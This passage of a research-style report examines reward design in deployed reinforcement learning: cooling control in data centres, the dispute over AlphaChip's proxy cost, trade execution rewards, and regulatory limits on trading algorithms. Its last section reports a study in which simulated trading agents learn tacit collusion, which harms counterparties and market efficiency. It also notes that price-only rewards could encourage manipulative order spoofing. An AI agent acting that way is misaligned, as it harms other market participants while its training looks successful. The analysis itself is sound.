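They also tested the cold-aisle weight on a small rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where the limit was 22°C. The table gives cooling energy as a percentage of server energy:

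| Cold-aisle weight | Low server load | High server load |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 29.66% | 26.89% |
| Five times the default | 29.37% | 27.50% |
| Ten times the default | 30.95% | 26.05% |

The temperature stayed within the limit in every test, and Zhan and colleagues concluded that the reward needed little tuning, but the evidence for this is thin. Each test lasted six hours, and at high load the system used the least energy under the strictest penalty, which suggests that other variation affected energy use more than the weight did. They also tried only stricter penalties, so the tests can't show how far the weight could be lowered before the room overheated.

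The live data centre had other protections besides the penalty. Training discouraged the policy from straying far from the old controllers' actions, and the researchers tuned the strength of that discouragement. The operator first let the system control four units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the system broke no temperature limits and improved the units' energy efficiency by 14–21%.

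The first tests, with four units, ran in the three days after the baseline measurements and gave improvements of 14–18%. The tests with every unit gave 20–21%, but they came months later, so changes in season or equipment could have affected the results. The policy also tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, which can shift work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found that water temperature and pump speed stayed steady after the policy took over, which is reassuring, but neither directly measures the chillers' electricity use.

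### Penalties compared with constraints

The cold aisles in China stayed well below the temperature limit, so the lack of violations there doesn't show that the penalty would prevent them when temperatures are closer to the limit. On the small rig, two competing learning methods used less energy but let the temperature exceed the limit too often. Checking each proposed action could have prevented some of those violations, regardless of how the policy had learned.

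*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a study with more direct evidence. Imitating an existing controller before training and correcting the policy's actions afterwards led to far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the reward, while still saving substantial power. Because the comparison changed both steps at once, the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

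Constraints are also easier to revise than reward penalties. If a manager lowers BCOOLER's water limit by one degree, the program can apply the new limit at its next decision without retraining. Changing the 25°C limit in Zhan and colleagues' reward requires recalculating the rewards in the historical data and training a new policy. But their policy can act without predicting and checking thousands of alternatives. Its gradual penalty also discourages temperatures close to the limit as well as those above it.

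### Deployments in 2026

Equinix, a data centre company, combines the two approaches. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes a model that makes small changes to air temperature and humidity and learns to repeat those that reduce energy use. A separate program blocks any recommendation that would take the site outside its safe range and reports the rejection to the model, which learns to avoid similar recommendations. The exact size of this negative feedback matters less than that of an ordinary penalty, because the unsafe action never reaches the equipment. Equinix reports annual savings of 900 MWh at a site in Frankfurt and is considering a wider rollout.

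In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba test candidate actions in a digital twin, a simulation that they keep updating with live sensor data. Their method replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, then chooses the best candidate. They acknowledge that this correction can reduce performance, since the nearest safe action may not be the most efficient. An engineer can also review the choice when it involves a trade-off that the reward doesn't cover. In case studies on a real cooling system, the method cut energy use by up to 4.09% without breaking service requirements.

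A system from the start-up FLUIX AI has also taken direct control of cooling at TenHats, a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, within limits set by the operators. FLUIX AI (2026) reports no breaches of service requirements and modelled savings of 0.4 MWh a day, or about 17 kW. The site's total energy use per unit of computing energy fell from 1.36 to 1.27. These figures imply a computing load of about 190 kW. The company projects that the system could free up to 130 kW of capacity at full load, but this would require the same improvement at nearly eight times the current load, which the company has not yet tested. TenHats has contracted to keep the system running.

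Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings aren't always comparable and may say little about what another operator would achieve. The main results in this section measure quite different things:

| System | Saving | What the percentage measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER | 9% and 13% | Energy used by the chiller plant | Old rules on alternate days |
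| Google, 2018 | 12%, rising to about 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | Before AI control |
| Simulator-trained airflow controller | 20% | Energy used by supply fans | Previous airflow control |
| Server rooms in China | 14–21% | Air-cooling energy relative to server energy | Old controllers on other days |
| TenHats | 6.6% | Site energy relative to computing energy | Before AI control |

The 21% improvement in China, for example, cut the air-cooling units' energy use from about 4.3% of the servers' consumption to 3.4%, a saving equal to roughly 1% of the electricity the servers used.

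## How Google's chip placement system scores a layout

Google's chip placement system, now called AlphaChip, trains on a quick estimate of a layout's quality because measuring the real result can take days. Researchers have argued for years about whether the system beats older methods, and in doing so they have produced unusually detailed figures on how well the estimate matches the real result.

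### Why the real result is too slow

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block has up to a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to place the macros in TPUs, the chips Google designs to run AI. The policy places the macros one at a time, largest first, on a grid that averages 30 rows and 30 columns. A simpler program then positions clusters of standard cells. The policy receives a single reward, when the layout is complete.

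The outcome measures are the power, area and timing of the finished block. Designers judge timing by slack, which is how long before its deadline a signal arrives. A late signal has negative slack. The worst negative slack is the slack of the signal that misses its deadline by the most, and the total negative slack is the sum across all late signals.

Designers evaluate a layout by running commercial software that places every cell and routes every wire, which can take up to 72 hours. A policy needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, and at 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations run one after another would take 82 years. So Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a reward that a computer could calculate in a few milliseconds.

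### The proxy cost

Their solution is a formula that they call the proxy cost:

cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density.

The reward is the negative of this cost. Google released part of the calculation only as a compiled program, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reverse-engineered the details in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023).

The program estimates wirelength without routing wires. For each net, meaning a set of points that must be connected, it finds the smallest rectangle containing all the points and adds its width to its height. It divides this sum by the width plus height of the whole block, then averages over all the nets. If a net joins points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), its rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high. On a 10-by-10 block, that net scores 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35.

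Congestion measures how much of the wiring space a layout would use. The program draws a simple path for each net, often an L shape, and adds up the horizontal and vertical wiring demand in each grid cell. It also counts the space that macros block. The congestion term is the average of the highest 5% of these values, although the 2021 paper used the most congested 10% of grid cells. Density is the average fullness of the fullest 10% of grid cells.

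Mirhoseini and colleagues left timing and power out of the formula and used wirelength as a proxy for both, since shorter wires tend to be faster and use less power. They also made density a constraint, so the policy can't put a macro in a grid cell if that would push the cell's density above 0.6.

### Three sets of weights

Google has published or recommended three different pairs of weights. The last column below shows wirelength's share of the total cost for one layout, which Google's policy produced for the BlackParrot processor. That layout's cost terms are 0.066 for wirelength, 1.053 for congestion and 0.755 for density.

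| Source | λ (congestion) | γ (density) | Wirelength's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 78% |
| Code released in 2022 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5% |
| Google engineers' advice, August 2022 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7% |

If the terms have the same scale in the paper and the code, the later weights make congestion count fifty times as much relative to wirelength. Reducing wirelength by 0.01 offsets an increase of 1.0 in congestion with the paper's weights, but only 0.02 with the later weights.

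Cheng and colleagues tried all three pairs of weights on two older benchmark circuits, with both Google's policy and simulated annealing. Annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve its score. On the first circuit, annealing with the 2021 weights gave a wirelength term 13% lower than with both weights at 0.5. But after another program had placed every standard cell individually, the estimated total wirelength was 11% higher. The density term had risen by a quarter, so the macros may have left the cells too little room near what they connect to. With Google's policy, the 2021 weights made the final wirelength 4% lower. The changes on the second circuit were smaller but in the same directions. These were single runs, so part of the difference may be noise, but they show that putting more weight on wirelength doesn't reliably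 shorten the wires.

Google also lowered the reward for an infeasible layout from −1 in the August 2022 code to −4 by February 2025. A layout is infeasible if, for example, it leaves no legal position for a later macro. The benchmark described in Farama's *CircuitTraining Ariane v0* uses −1.

The change in weights may explain why a reward of −1 for failure was no longer low enough. With the 2021 weights, a typical layout costs around 0.1, so −1 is a severe penalty. With both weights at 0.5, Google's policy produced a layout costing 1.253 for a design called MemPool Group, a reward of −1.253. The policy would have scored higher by failing, much as the driving rewards in the earlier audit could favour a crash over staying parked. It did finish the layout, so it hadn't learned to exploit this. A reward of −4 is lower than any finished layout received in the critics' later tests, though Google's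 policy had once scored −4.07 on an older benchmark circuit.

### The BlackParrot layouts

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of whether layouts with lower proxy costs turn out better after routing. They used Google's own program to calculate the proxy cost of layouts from several methods, then ran each layout through commercial software to get the final results.

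One of their test designs was a four-core version of BlackParrot with 220 macros, laid out for NanGate45, a public 45-nanometre manufacturing process used in research. They set both weights to 0.5.

| Layout made by | Wirelength | Congestion | Density | Proxy cost | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.054 | 0.936 | 0.711 | 0.878 | −3,012.8 |
| Google's policy, pre-trained | 0.066 | 1.053 | 0.755 | 0.970 | −1,486.5 |
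| Cadence's commercial placer | 0.050 | 1.066 | 0.882 | 1.024 | −356.2 |
| Google's policy, from scratch | 0.096 | 1.132 | 0.790 | 1.057 | −1,203.4 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 0.050 | 1.153 | 1.049 | 1.151 | −868.0 |
| Human experts | 0.054 | 1.260 | 1.158 | 1.263 | −321.9 |

The costs for the first and last layouts are

annealing: 0.054 + 0.5 × 0.936 + 0.5 × 0.711 ≈ 0.878

human: 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.260 + 0.5 × 1.158 = 1.263.

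The layout from simulated annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst slack. Its signals are late by more than nine times as much in total as those in the human layout, which has the worst proxy cost and the best slack.

Changing the weights can't fix this. The two layouts have the same wirelength term to three decimal places, and the annealed layout is lower on the other two terms, so it would score better than the human layout for any positive λ and γ. Engineers would have to change the terms themselves, for instance by adding one that measures timing.

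The weights do affect how the other layouts compare. Across all six layouts, Kendall's tau between the ranking by proxy cost and the ranking by slack is −0.73, close to a complete reversal. With the 2021 weights, the commercial placer's layout would have the lowest proxy cost and tau would be about 0.07, so proxy cost would be almost unrelated to timing.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine combinations of design and manufacturing process. BlackParrot on NanGate45 was the only one in which the layout with the lowest proxy cost had the worst slack. In five of the nine, however, the human layout had the highest proxy cost and the best or joint-best slack.

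The pattern is weaker for the same processor on other manufacturing processes. On a 7-nanometre research process, simulated annealing again had the lowest proxy cost, at 0.808, but its total negative slack of −424.8 ns was third best of six and not far behind the human layout's −356.6 ns. On a commercial 12-nanometre process, the proxy ranked the five automated layouts fairly well, with a tau of 0.6, but it put the human layout last even though that layout had the best slack. For MemPool Group on the 12-nanometre process, the layout with the best slack had the second-lowest proxy cost.

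### How closely the cost follows the final results

Google's policy trains on its own layouts, so it also matters whether a lower proxy cost among those layouts predicts a better final result. Cheng and colleagues checked this twice on Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros. The table gives Kendall's tau between the proxy cost and each final result. A positive value means that layouts with lower proxy costs tended to have better final results.

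| Final result | 2023: 15 layouts, 45 nm | 2025: 30 layouts, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of routed wire | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Area | −0.010 | 0.058 |

Even if the cost and the result were unrelated, tau would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 for 15 layouts and 0.13 for 30. None of the 2023 figures is clearly different from zero. In the larger study, the cost correlates somewhat with wire length and power, but not clearly with timing.

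In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reply to the first study on behalf of Google's team. They point out that the correlations with wire length, power and timing were weak but positive, and that proxies in machine learning often correlate only weakly with the real goal. They also object that the study used a single design on an old process, for which the weights on congestion and density probably needed adjusting, and that Cheng and colleagues included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which left out most of the results in their own main table.

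The last objection is a good one, because restricting a sample to similar layouts tends to lower the correlation. A cost could be very good at separating terrible layouts from decent ones and still fail to identify the best of the decent ones. Early in training, separating terrible from decent may be enough to teach the policy something useful. But designers choose the final layout from the low-cost ones, so the restricted sample is the right one for judging that choice. The objection about old processes is now somewhat weaker, because the correlation with timing was no better at 7 nanometres.

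The updated assessment also contains some evidence in the proxy's favour. To study random variation, Cheng and colleagues trained Google's policy nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane design. The proxy cost ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, while total negative slack ranged from −59.9 to −355.0 ns. Even so, layouts with a lower proxy cost mostly had better slack, with a tau of 0.72 across the nine runs. The larger sample of 30 layouts, with a tau of 0.09, is the better guide, but such a large difference on the same design suggests that the relationship depends heavily on which layouts one compares.

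### The dispute over the algorithm

Most of the public argument has been about whether reinforcement learning is a good way to find layouts at all. That is a separate question from whether the proxy cost is a good measure of a layout, since a policy could be excellent at lowering a poor proxy cost or bad at lowering a good one.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their policy with RePlAce and with human designers on five TPU blocks. The policy's layouts had better worst negative slack than the human layouts on all five blocks. Their total negative slack was better on two blocks and worse on three, including one block where it was 170 ns, compared with 98.1 ns for the human layout. The researchers concluded that the policy's layouts were comparable to or better than human ones, and that the policy produced them in under six hours, while people took months.

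Another group at Google wrote a manuscript claiming that well-designed simulated annealing did better than Google's policy. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support the manuscript's claims, and that Google declined to publish it. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues, who worked outside Google, reached a conclusion similar to the manuscript's. In their experiments, annealing had a lower proxy cost than Google's policy in four of six tests, and human experts got better final results on the large designs.

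In their rebuttal, Goldie and colleagues argue that this wasn't a fair test of their method. The critics hadn't pre-trained the policy on other blocks, which lets it improve with experience. They also used 26 programs instead of 512 to collect training data, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training too early on several designs. In 2024, Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, reviewed the evidence and questioned Google's original findings. Goldie and colleagues object that he had co-written the internal manuscript without saying so, and that he worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing software.

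The journal Nature investigated the original paper and attached an editor's note to it in September 2023. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by Google's team. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor at the journal had concluded there was "little that actually needs correcting". Google also released a policy already trained on 20 TPU blocks.

For the updated assessment, Cheng and colleagues used that policy, increased the number of data-collecting programs to 256, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. Annealing now had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine tests. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, annealing used 896 CPU-hours and Google's policy used 21,507, counting each graphics processor as ten CPUs. Cheng and colleagues had answered most of the objections, though they still used less hardware than the 2021 paper and kept both weights at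 0.5 for every process.

In their tests, annealing did better on proxy cost, but Google's pre-trained policy had better total negative slack in six of the nine. This disagreement between the two measures is a problem for the proxy, whichever method is better.

Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip comes from its own products. Goldie and colleagues report that the company used AlphaChip layouts for 10 blocks in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next, 25 in a third called Trillium, and 7 in its Axion processors. They also describe a blind comparison from May 2020, in which Google's chip designers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final results. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, and tied on the remaining blocks. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the detailed comparison.

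Google is very unlikely to knowingly put bad layouts into chips it depends on, and the blind comparison used real outcomes. This is good evidence that the system is useful on the kind of chip Google built it for. It is weaker evidence that the reward tracks the outcome, because designers check the final results before they accept a layout. The system could therefore be very useful even if it produces some poor layouts along with excellent ones, as long as the designers can tell them apart.

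### Learning a better proxy

The problem extends beyond Google's formula, since many placement methods aim mainly to shorten the estimated wirelength. ChiPBench, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, ran six AI placement methods on 20 circuits through to the final result. Chen and Han (2026) report in *PPAPlace* that all six did worse overall than Hier-RTLMP, a placer that uses the design's logical structure and doesn't optimise wirelength alone. The correlation between the macros' estimated wirelength and worst negative slack was −0.08, which is close to zero.

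Chen and Han looked for an earlier stage in the design process at which engineers could predict the final timing. They produced 20 layouts for each of ten circuits by varying the settings of Hier-RTLMP, and measured the timing at each stage. The correlations below, on a scale from −1 to 1, compare the layouts' ranking by timing at each stage with their final ranking.

| Measurement | Average correlation with final worst slack | Time per layout |
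|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength | −0.03 | Under 1 minute |
| Timing before clock wiring | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| Timing after clock wiring | 0.38 | 8 minutes |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 12 minutes |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the final result) | 3.7 hours |

Global routing gives each wire a rough path, and detailed routing then fixes its exact position. Most of the information about timing is available after global routing. The correlation for timing at that stage was also consistent across circuits, at least 0.78 on all ten, whereas the correlation for timing after clock wiring ranged from −0.31 to 0.83.

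Twelve minutes is still too long, because training must calculate the reward tens of thousands of times. Engineers can instead measure a few thousand layouts in advance and train a model to predict the result for new ones, much as a reward model predicts human judgements. LaMPlace, a system from 2025, predicts timing from the distances between macros. According to Chen and Han, its training data came mainly from timing estimates made before clock wiring, the stage with a correlation of only 0.05.

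PPAPlace learns from 5,000 layouts measured after global routing, and its model takes the standard cells as well as the macros as input. To find out which of these changes from LaMPlace mattered, the researchers trained four versions and used Kendall's tau to compare each one's predicted ranking with the true one. Tau was 0.08 with LaMPlace's approach, 0.13 with the standard cells added, 0.18 with the better training data, and 0.31 with both changes.

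The model's performance on new circuits depends on how it is tested. Tau averaged 0.58 on five circuits outside its training data, but three of these were closely related to circuits it had trained on. When Chen and Han trained it on nine circuits and tested it on the tenth, tau was between 0.07 and 0.28.

PPAPlace adds the predicted timing, with its own weight, to the objective of DREAMPlace, a program that normally minimises wirelength and density by gradually moving all the components. PPAPlace doesn't use reinforcement learning. The table gives average final results on five test circuits as multiples of Hier-RTLMP's results, and lower is better.

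| Method | What it optimises | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | Wirelength and density | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| LaMPlace | Timing predicted from early estimates | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| PPAPlace | Wirelength, density and timing predicted from routed layouts | 0.78 | 0.49 |

These systems also search for layouts in different ways, so the proxy doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, PPAPlace is built on DREAMPlace, which did much worse than Hier-RTLMP, and adding the learned term made it better than Hier-RTLMP.

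Chen and Han also had to tune the weight of the new term. On one circuit, they tried weights of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, which gave worst-slack ratios of 0.92, 0.87, 0.82 and 0.90. They chose 0.01 and used it for every circuit. The circuit they tuned on was one of the five in the final comparison, so its result is slightly biased in their method's favor.

A learned proxy can also fail when a program optimises it too far. PPAPlace finishes by adjusting the macros in small steps to improve the predicted timing. On the circuit used for tuning, 20 steps cut the true worst-slack ratio from 0.82 to 0.76. After step 22 the true timing got slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.77 after 50 steps, because the layout no longer resembled those the model had learned from. The program keeps the layout with the best predicted timing, but this can't protect against errors in the prediction. Running global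 routing on a few of the last layouts would show whether the true timing had improved, and would add 12 minutes per layout.

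## Trading systems and the limits around them

Trading firms publish little about their reward functions, probably because rivals could copy them or trade against them. JPMorgan and the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) have both said that they trade with reinforcement learning and have described their rewards in outline. Most of the exact formulas come from research on simulated markets. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, but the team tested its policy in a simulator, and the paper isn't evidence that the bank uses the policy.

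JPMorgan and RBC use reinforcement learning for order execution. After a client decides what to buy or sell, the system decides when to place the orders and at what prices.

### Selling a large block

An exchange keeps a list of the shares on offer at each price. RBC Borealis, Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm, gives an example with 500 shares on offer at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01. Someone who buys all 750 at once pays more for the last 250 and leaves a higher price for the next buyer. This effect is called market impact. A large sale pushes the price down in the same way. Splitting the order into smaller "child" orders reduces the impact but takes longer, and the price may move unfavorably in the meantime.

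The usual measure of the total cost is implementation shortfall, the gap between what an order would have earned at the starting price and what it did earn. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), a research paper on execution, gives the formula for a sale as

shortfall = (Q × p₀ − Σ xₜpₜ) ÷ (Q × p₀),

where Q is the number of shares, p₀ is the price at the start, and xₜ is the number sold at step t for the price pₜ. A fund that sells 100,000 shares starting at $50 and receives $4,990,000 has a shortfall of $10,000, or 0.2%.

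*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) defines the reward for each step as the cash received minus the value of the same shares at the starting price, all divided by the size of the whole order. At the deadline, the policy has to sell any remaining shares at whatever prices are available. Without that rule, a policy could avoid a bad score by leaving the hardest part of the order unsold.

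Clients also care about how uncertain the cost is, so a common reward is

reward = −(average cost) − λ × (variance of the cost),

where λ (lambda) is the risk-aversion weight. Suppose the fund's 100,000 shares would lose 10 cents each if it sold them all at once. Smaller sales lower the price in proportion, and the price recovers before the next sale. Meanwhile it also drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 10 cents an hour.

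| Schedule | Average cost | Standard deviation | Reward at λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal sales, an hour apart | $2,500 | $9,354 | −3,375 | −11,250 | −90,000 |
| Two equal sales, an hour apart | $5,000 | $5,000 | −5,250 | −7,500 | −30,000 |
| One immediate sale | $10,000 | $0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

The slowest schedule scores highest when λ is below 0.00004, and the immediate sale scores highest when λ is above 0.0002. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same range of behaviour in policies trained with a related volatility penalty. A trader with no risk aversion splits the order evenly, and an extremely risk-averse one sells everything in one step.

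Few clients could say whether they want a λ of 0.0001, but it is easier to judge when expressed in dollars. At that setting, the fund would pay $2,500 to eliminate a risk with a standard deviation of $5,000.

A trading firm learns what an order cost as soon as the order finishes, much sooner than a chip designer learns a layout's final timing. But luck accounts for most of the result. If a new policy saved $500 per order on the slowest schedule above, the firm would need about 2,800 orders under each policy for the measured saving to be twice its standard error.

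### JPMorgan's order placement engine

In 2018 JPMorgan was running the second generation of a reinforcement learning engine for placing orders, according to *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*. Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) worked on the bank's trading systems and wrote the paper partly to show academics what made the problem hard.

Clients want several things at once, and Bacoyannis and colleagues conclude that "there are no solutions, only trade-offs". A client might ask the bank to limit market impact or exposure to price swings, keep purchases and sales in balance, or avoid too much exposure to one industry.

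The engineers also can't easily score individual trades, because a sale that looks bad now may look excellent by the end of the day if the price keeps falling. One reward they suggest is the price achieved relative to the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of all trades in the share over the period, weighted by trade size. They describe the underlying goal, blending in with the rest of the market, as "not necessarily unique or best".

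JPMorgan divided the problem into parts with different rewards. Some policies learned short-term tasks, such as how to place an order that trades immediately or one that waits for a better price. Other policies learned over longer periods how to combine these tasks. The engineers also tried dropping step-by-step rewards and searching for good settings by scoring each whole order. They report that this saved time and improved execution, but they give no figures.

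To deal with risk, they propose replacing the average reward with a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed result that a client would consider as good as the gamble:

CE = U⁻¹(E[U(result)]).

The utility function U measures how much the client values each result, and E is the average over possible results. If U(x) = −e^(−ax) and the results follow a normal distribution, the certainty equivalent is the average minus a/2 times the variance, which is the earlier reward with λ = a/2. However, this utility function penalises a small chance of a very large loss more heavily than the variance formula does.

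The certainty equivalent also affects the time horizon. Results further in the future are more uncertain, so a risk-averse client values them less. Bacoyannis and colleagues point out that this discounts future results without anyone having to choose a discount factor.

JPMorgan's engineers imposed prohibitions outside the learning process, much as the BCOOLER team did with temperature limits, because an agent can't learn from market data that a profitable action is forbidden. For example, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone trades can move the price in the agent's favour. This can be illegal manipulation, but a reward based only on price would encourage it.

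### RBC's Aiden

RBC's system, Aiden, chooses how aggressively to trade at each step. Its options range from trading immediately at the best available price to doing nothing or withdrawing its existing orders. A separate program turns that choice into specific orders. Aiden's inputs include several hundred measurements of the market and of its own recent behaviour, such as how many shares are left to trade.

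The reward is based on the gap between the market's volume-weighted average price (VWAP) and the price Aiden achieved. Nobody knows the VWAP until the period ends, so the feedback is delayed. RBC trains Aiden in a simulator built from historical data, sometimes with several agents competing in the same market. Bacoyannis and colleagues warn that their own simulators couldn't reproduce every property of real markets. The market's response to an agent's own orders is especially important here, because a simulator that understates it would teach a policy to trade too fast.

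Another weakness of VWAP as a benchmark is that a large order moves the average it is compared with. Suppose a share starts at $50.00 and an order accounts for 40% of all trading. The order sells at an average of $49.60 while everyone else trades at an average of $49.70. The VWAP is then $49.66, so the order appears to have lost only 6 cents a share, although it sold for 40 cents less than the starting price. Measuring against the starting price avoids this, but the reward then also reflects market movements the system didn't cause.

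In 2022 RBC introduced a second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, which aims to trade close to the price at the start of the order. An RBC article in The TRADE says the algorithm has more trading actions and an "enhanced reward system". The DESK's *RBC Capital Markets launches Aiden Arrival algorithm* says it works within "guardrails". Clients who choose between the two algorithms are in effect choosing between reward functions. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reports that the bank also plans to use the technology for currencies and interest-rate products.

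*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, recommends comparing reinforcement learning trading systems with an ordinary execution schedule for the same order, using a starting price fixed in advance. Tests should also report the worst outcomes and how often orders fail to complete. A policy with better average results may be unacceptable if it sometimes fails to finish a sale that a client needs to reduce risk. The review therefore calls for firm controls on completion, credit and price, even where reinforcement learning suits the task.

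### Limits on every order

Financial regulators require several such controls, whatever reward a firm uses. The main EU rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6. They remain in force, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range |
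| Maximum order size | Blocks orders of unusually large value or volume |
| Message limit | Prevents the firm from sending, changing or cancelling too many orders |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Position limit | Limits how large a holding a strategy can build up |
| Kill switch | Immediately cancels any or all of the firm's unfilled orders |

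With a 5% price collar around $50, a system couldn't offer shares below $47.50, even if its reward favoured selling at any price. RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading in real time, and automatic alerts must go out within five seconds of a problem.

The kill switch can't reverse completed trades. Stopping halfway through a sale also leaves the client holding shares it wanted to sell, so RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown.

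Limits on individual orders can miss a fault in the program that splits a large order into smaller ones. A program meant to sell 100,000 shares in batches of 100 could get stuck in a loop and sell 500,000 without exceeding a limit of 1,000 shares per order. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to check the original order, each smaller "child" order and the running total. The briefing followed a review of firms' controls after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. ESMA also says that traders shouldn't be able to override a hard limit by themselves or get round it by splitting up a blocked order.

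The US equivalent is the market access rule, introduced in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) and still in force. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls that limit their financial exposure. The rule largely lets firms choose their own limits, and badly chosen limits can be useless. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms' common failings. Some set thresholds too loosely for their business or couldn't justify them. Others raised credit limits during the day without approval, or had no procedure to ensure that temporary increases ended.

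### Testing and approving changes

Under RTS 6, someone designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before deployment and before any substantial update. The firm has to test it away from the live market and check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, contribute to disorderly trading or stop working under stress. The firm must record each material change to the software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Every year, the firm must review its algorithms, write a validation report and test whether its systems can handle twice their highest recent volumes.

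RTS 6 doesn't specifically mention AI, but ESMA's briefing on it defines a material change as anything that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules, and gives retraining a machine learning component as an example. A new risk-aversion weight would almost certainly qualify too, since it could turn a four-hour sale into an immediate one. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. The briefing is non-binding, although the regulation it interprets is law.

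US bank regulators have taken a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards and comparing their outputs with real outcomes. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get changes made. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

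The guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI. It isn't obvious whether a trading policy that places its own orders counts as agentic. The regulators probably meant to exclude systems built on language models, in which case the guidance would cover an execution policy like Aiden at a large US bank.

### Agents that learn to collude

All of these rules focus on what one firm's algorithms do. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies what happens when several learning agents trade in the same market. Its simulated speculators had private information about an asset's value and learned from their own trading profits. They ended up earning more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

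A simplified example shows why restraint is profitable. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price for both by $1.

| Shares bought by A and B | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

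The first row is the competitive result, because neither speculator can gain by changing only its own order. Both do better if they both buy less, but each can then gain by buying more, as A does in the last row.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which agents could sustain the restrained outcome. In the first, agents trade aggressively when price movements suggest that someone else has traded too aggressively, which makes it unprofitable to abandon restraint. This works when random trading doesn't obscure the signal too much. The second is a learning error. An agent stops using an aggressive strategy after losing money through bad luck, so it never discovers that the strategy would have been profitable on average. If all the agents make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and profits stay high.

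When the two speculators in the example hold back, the people on the other side of their trades lose $36,000 in total instead of $32,000. The price also ends up $6 below the share's true value instead of $4, so it is less informative to everyone else. Neither firm's reward measures these effects. Each firm sees only that its agent is making more money, so the training run looks successful.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) argues that this isn't collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and the researchers themselves say there was none. This is a serious objection to holding the firms liable, but it doesn't remove the cost to other traders. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable.

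Yang (2025), who discussed the research at a workshop, focused on whether the agents' behaviour matches the equilibria that economic theory predicts. The answer affects the remedy, because a better learning method might correct the agents' mistaken caution but could also make them better at punishing rivals.

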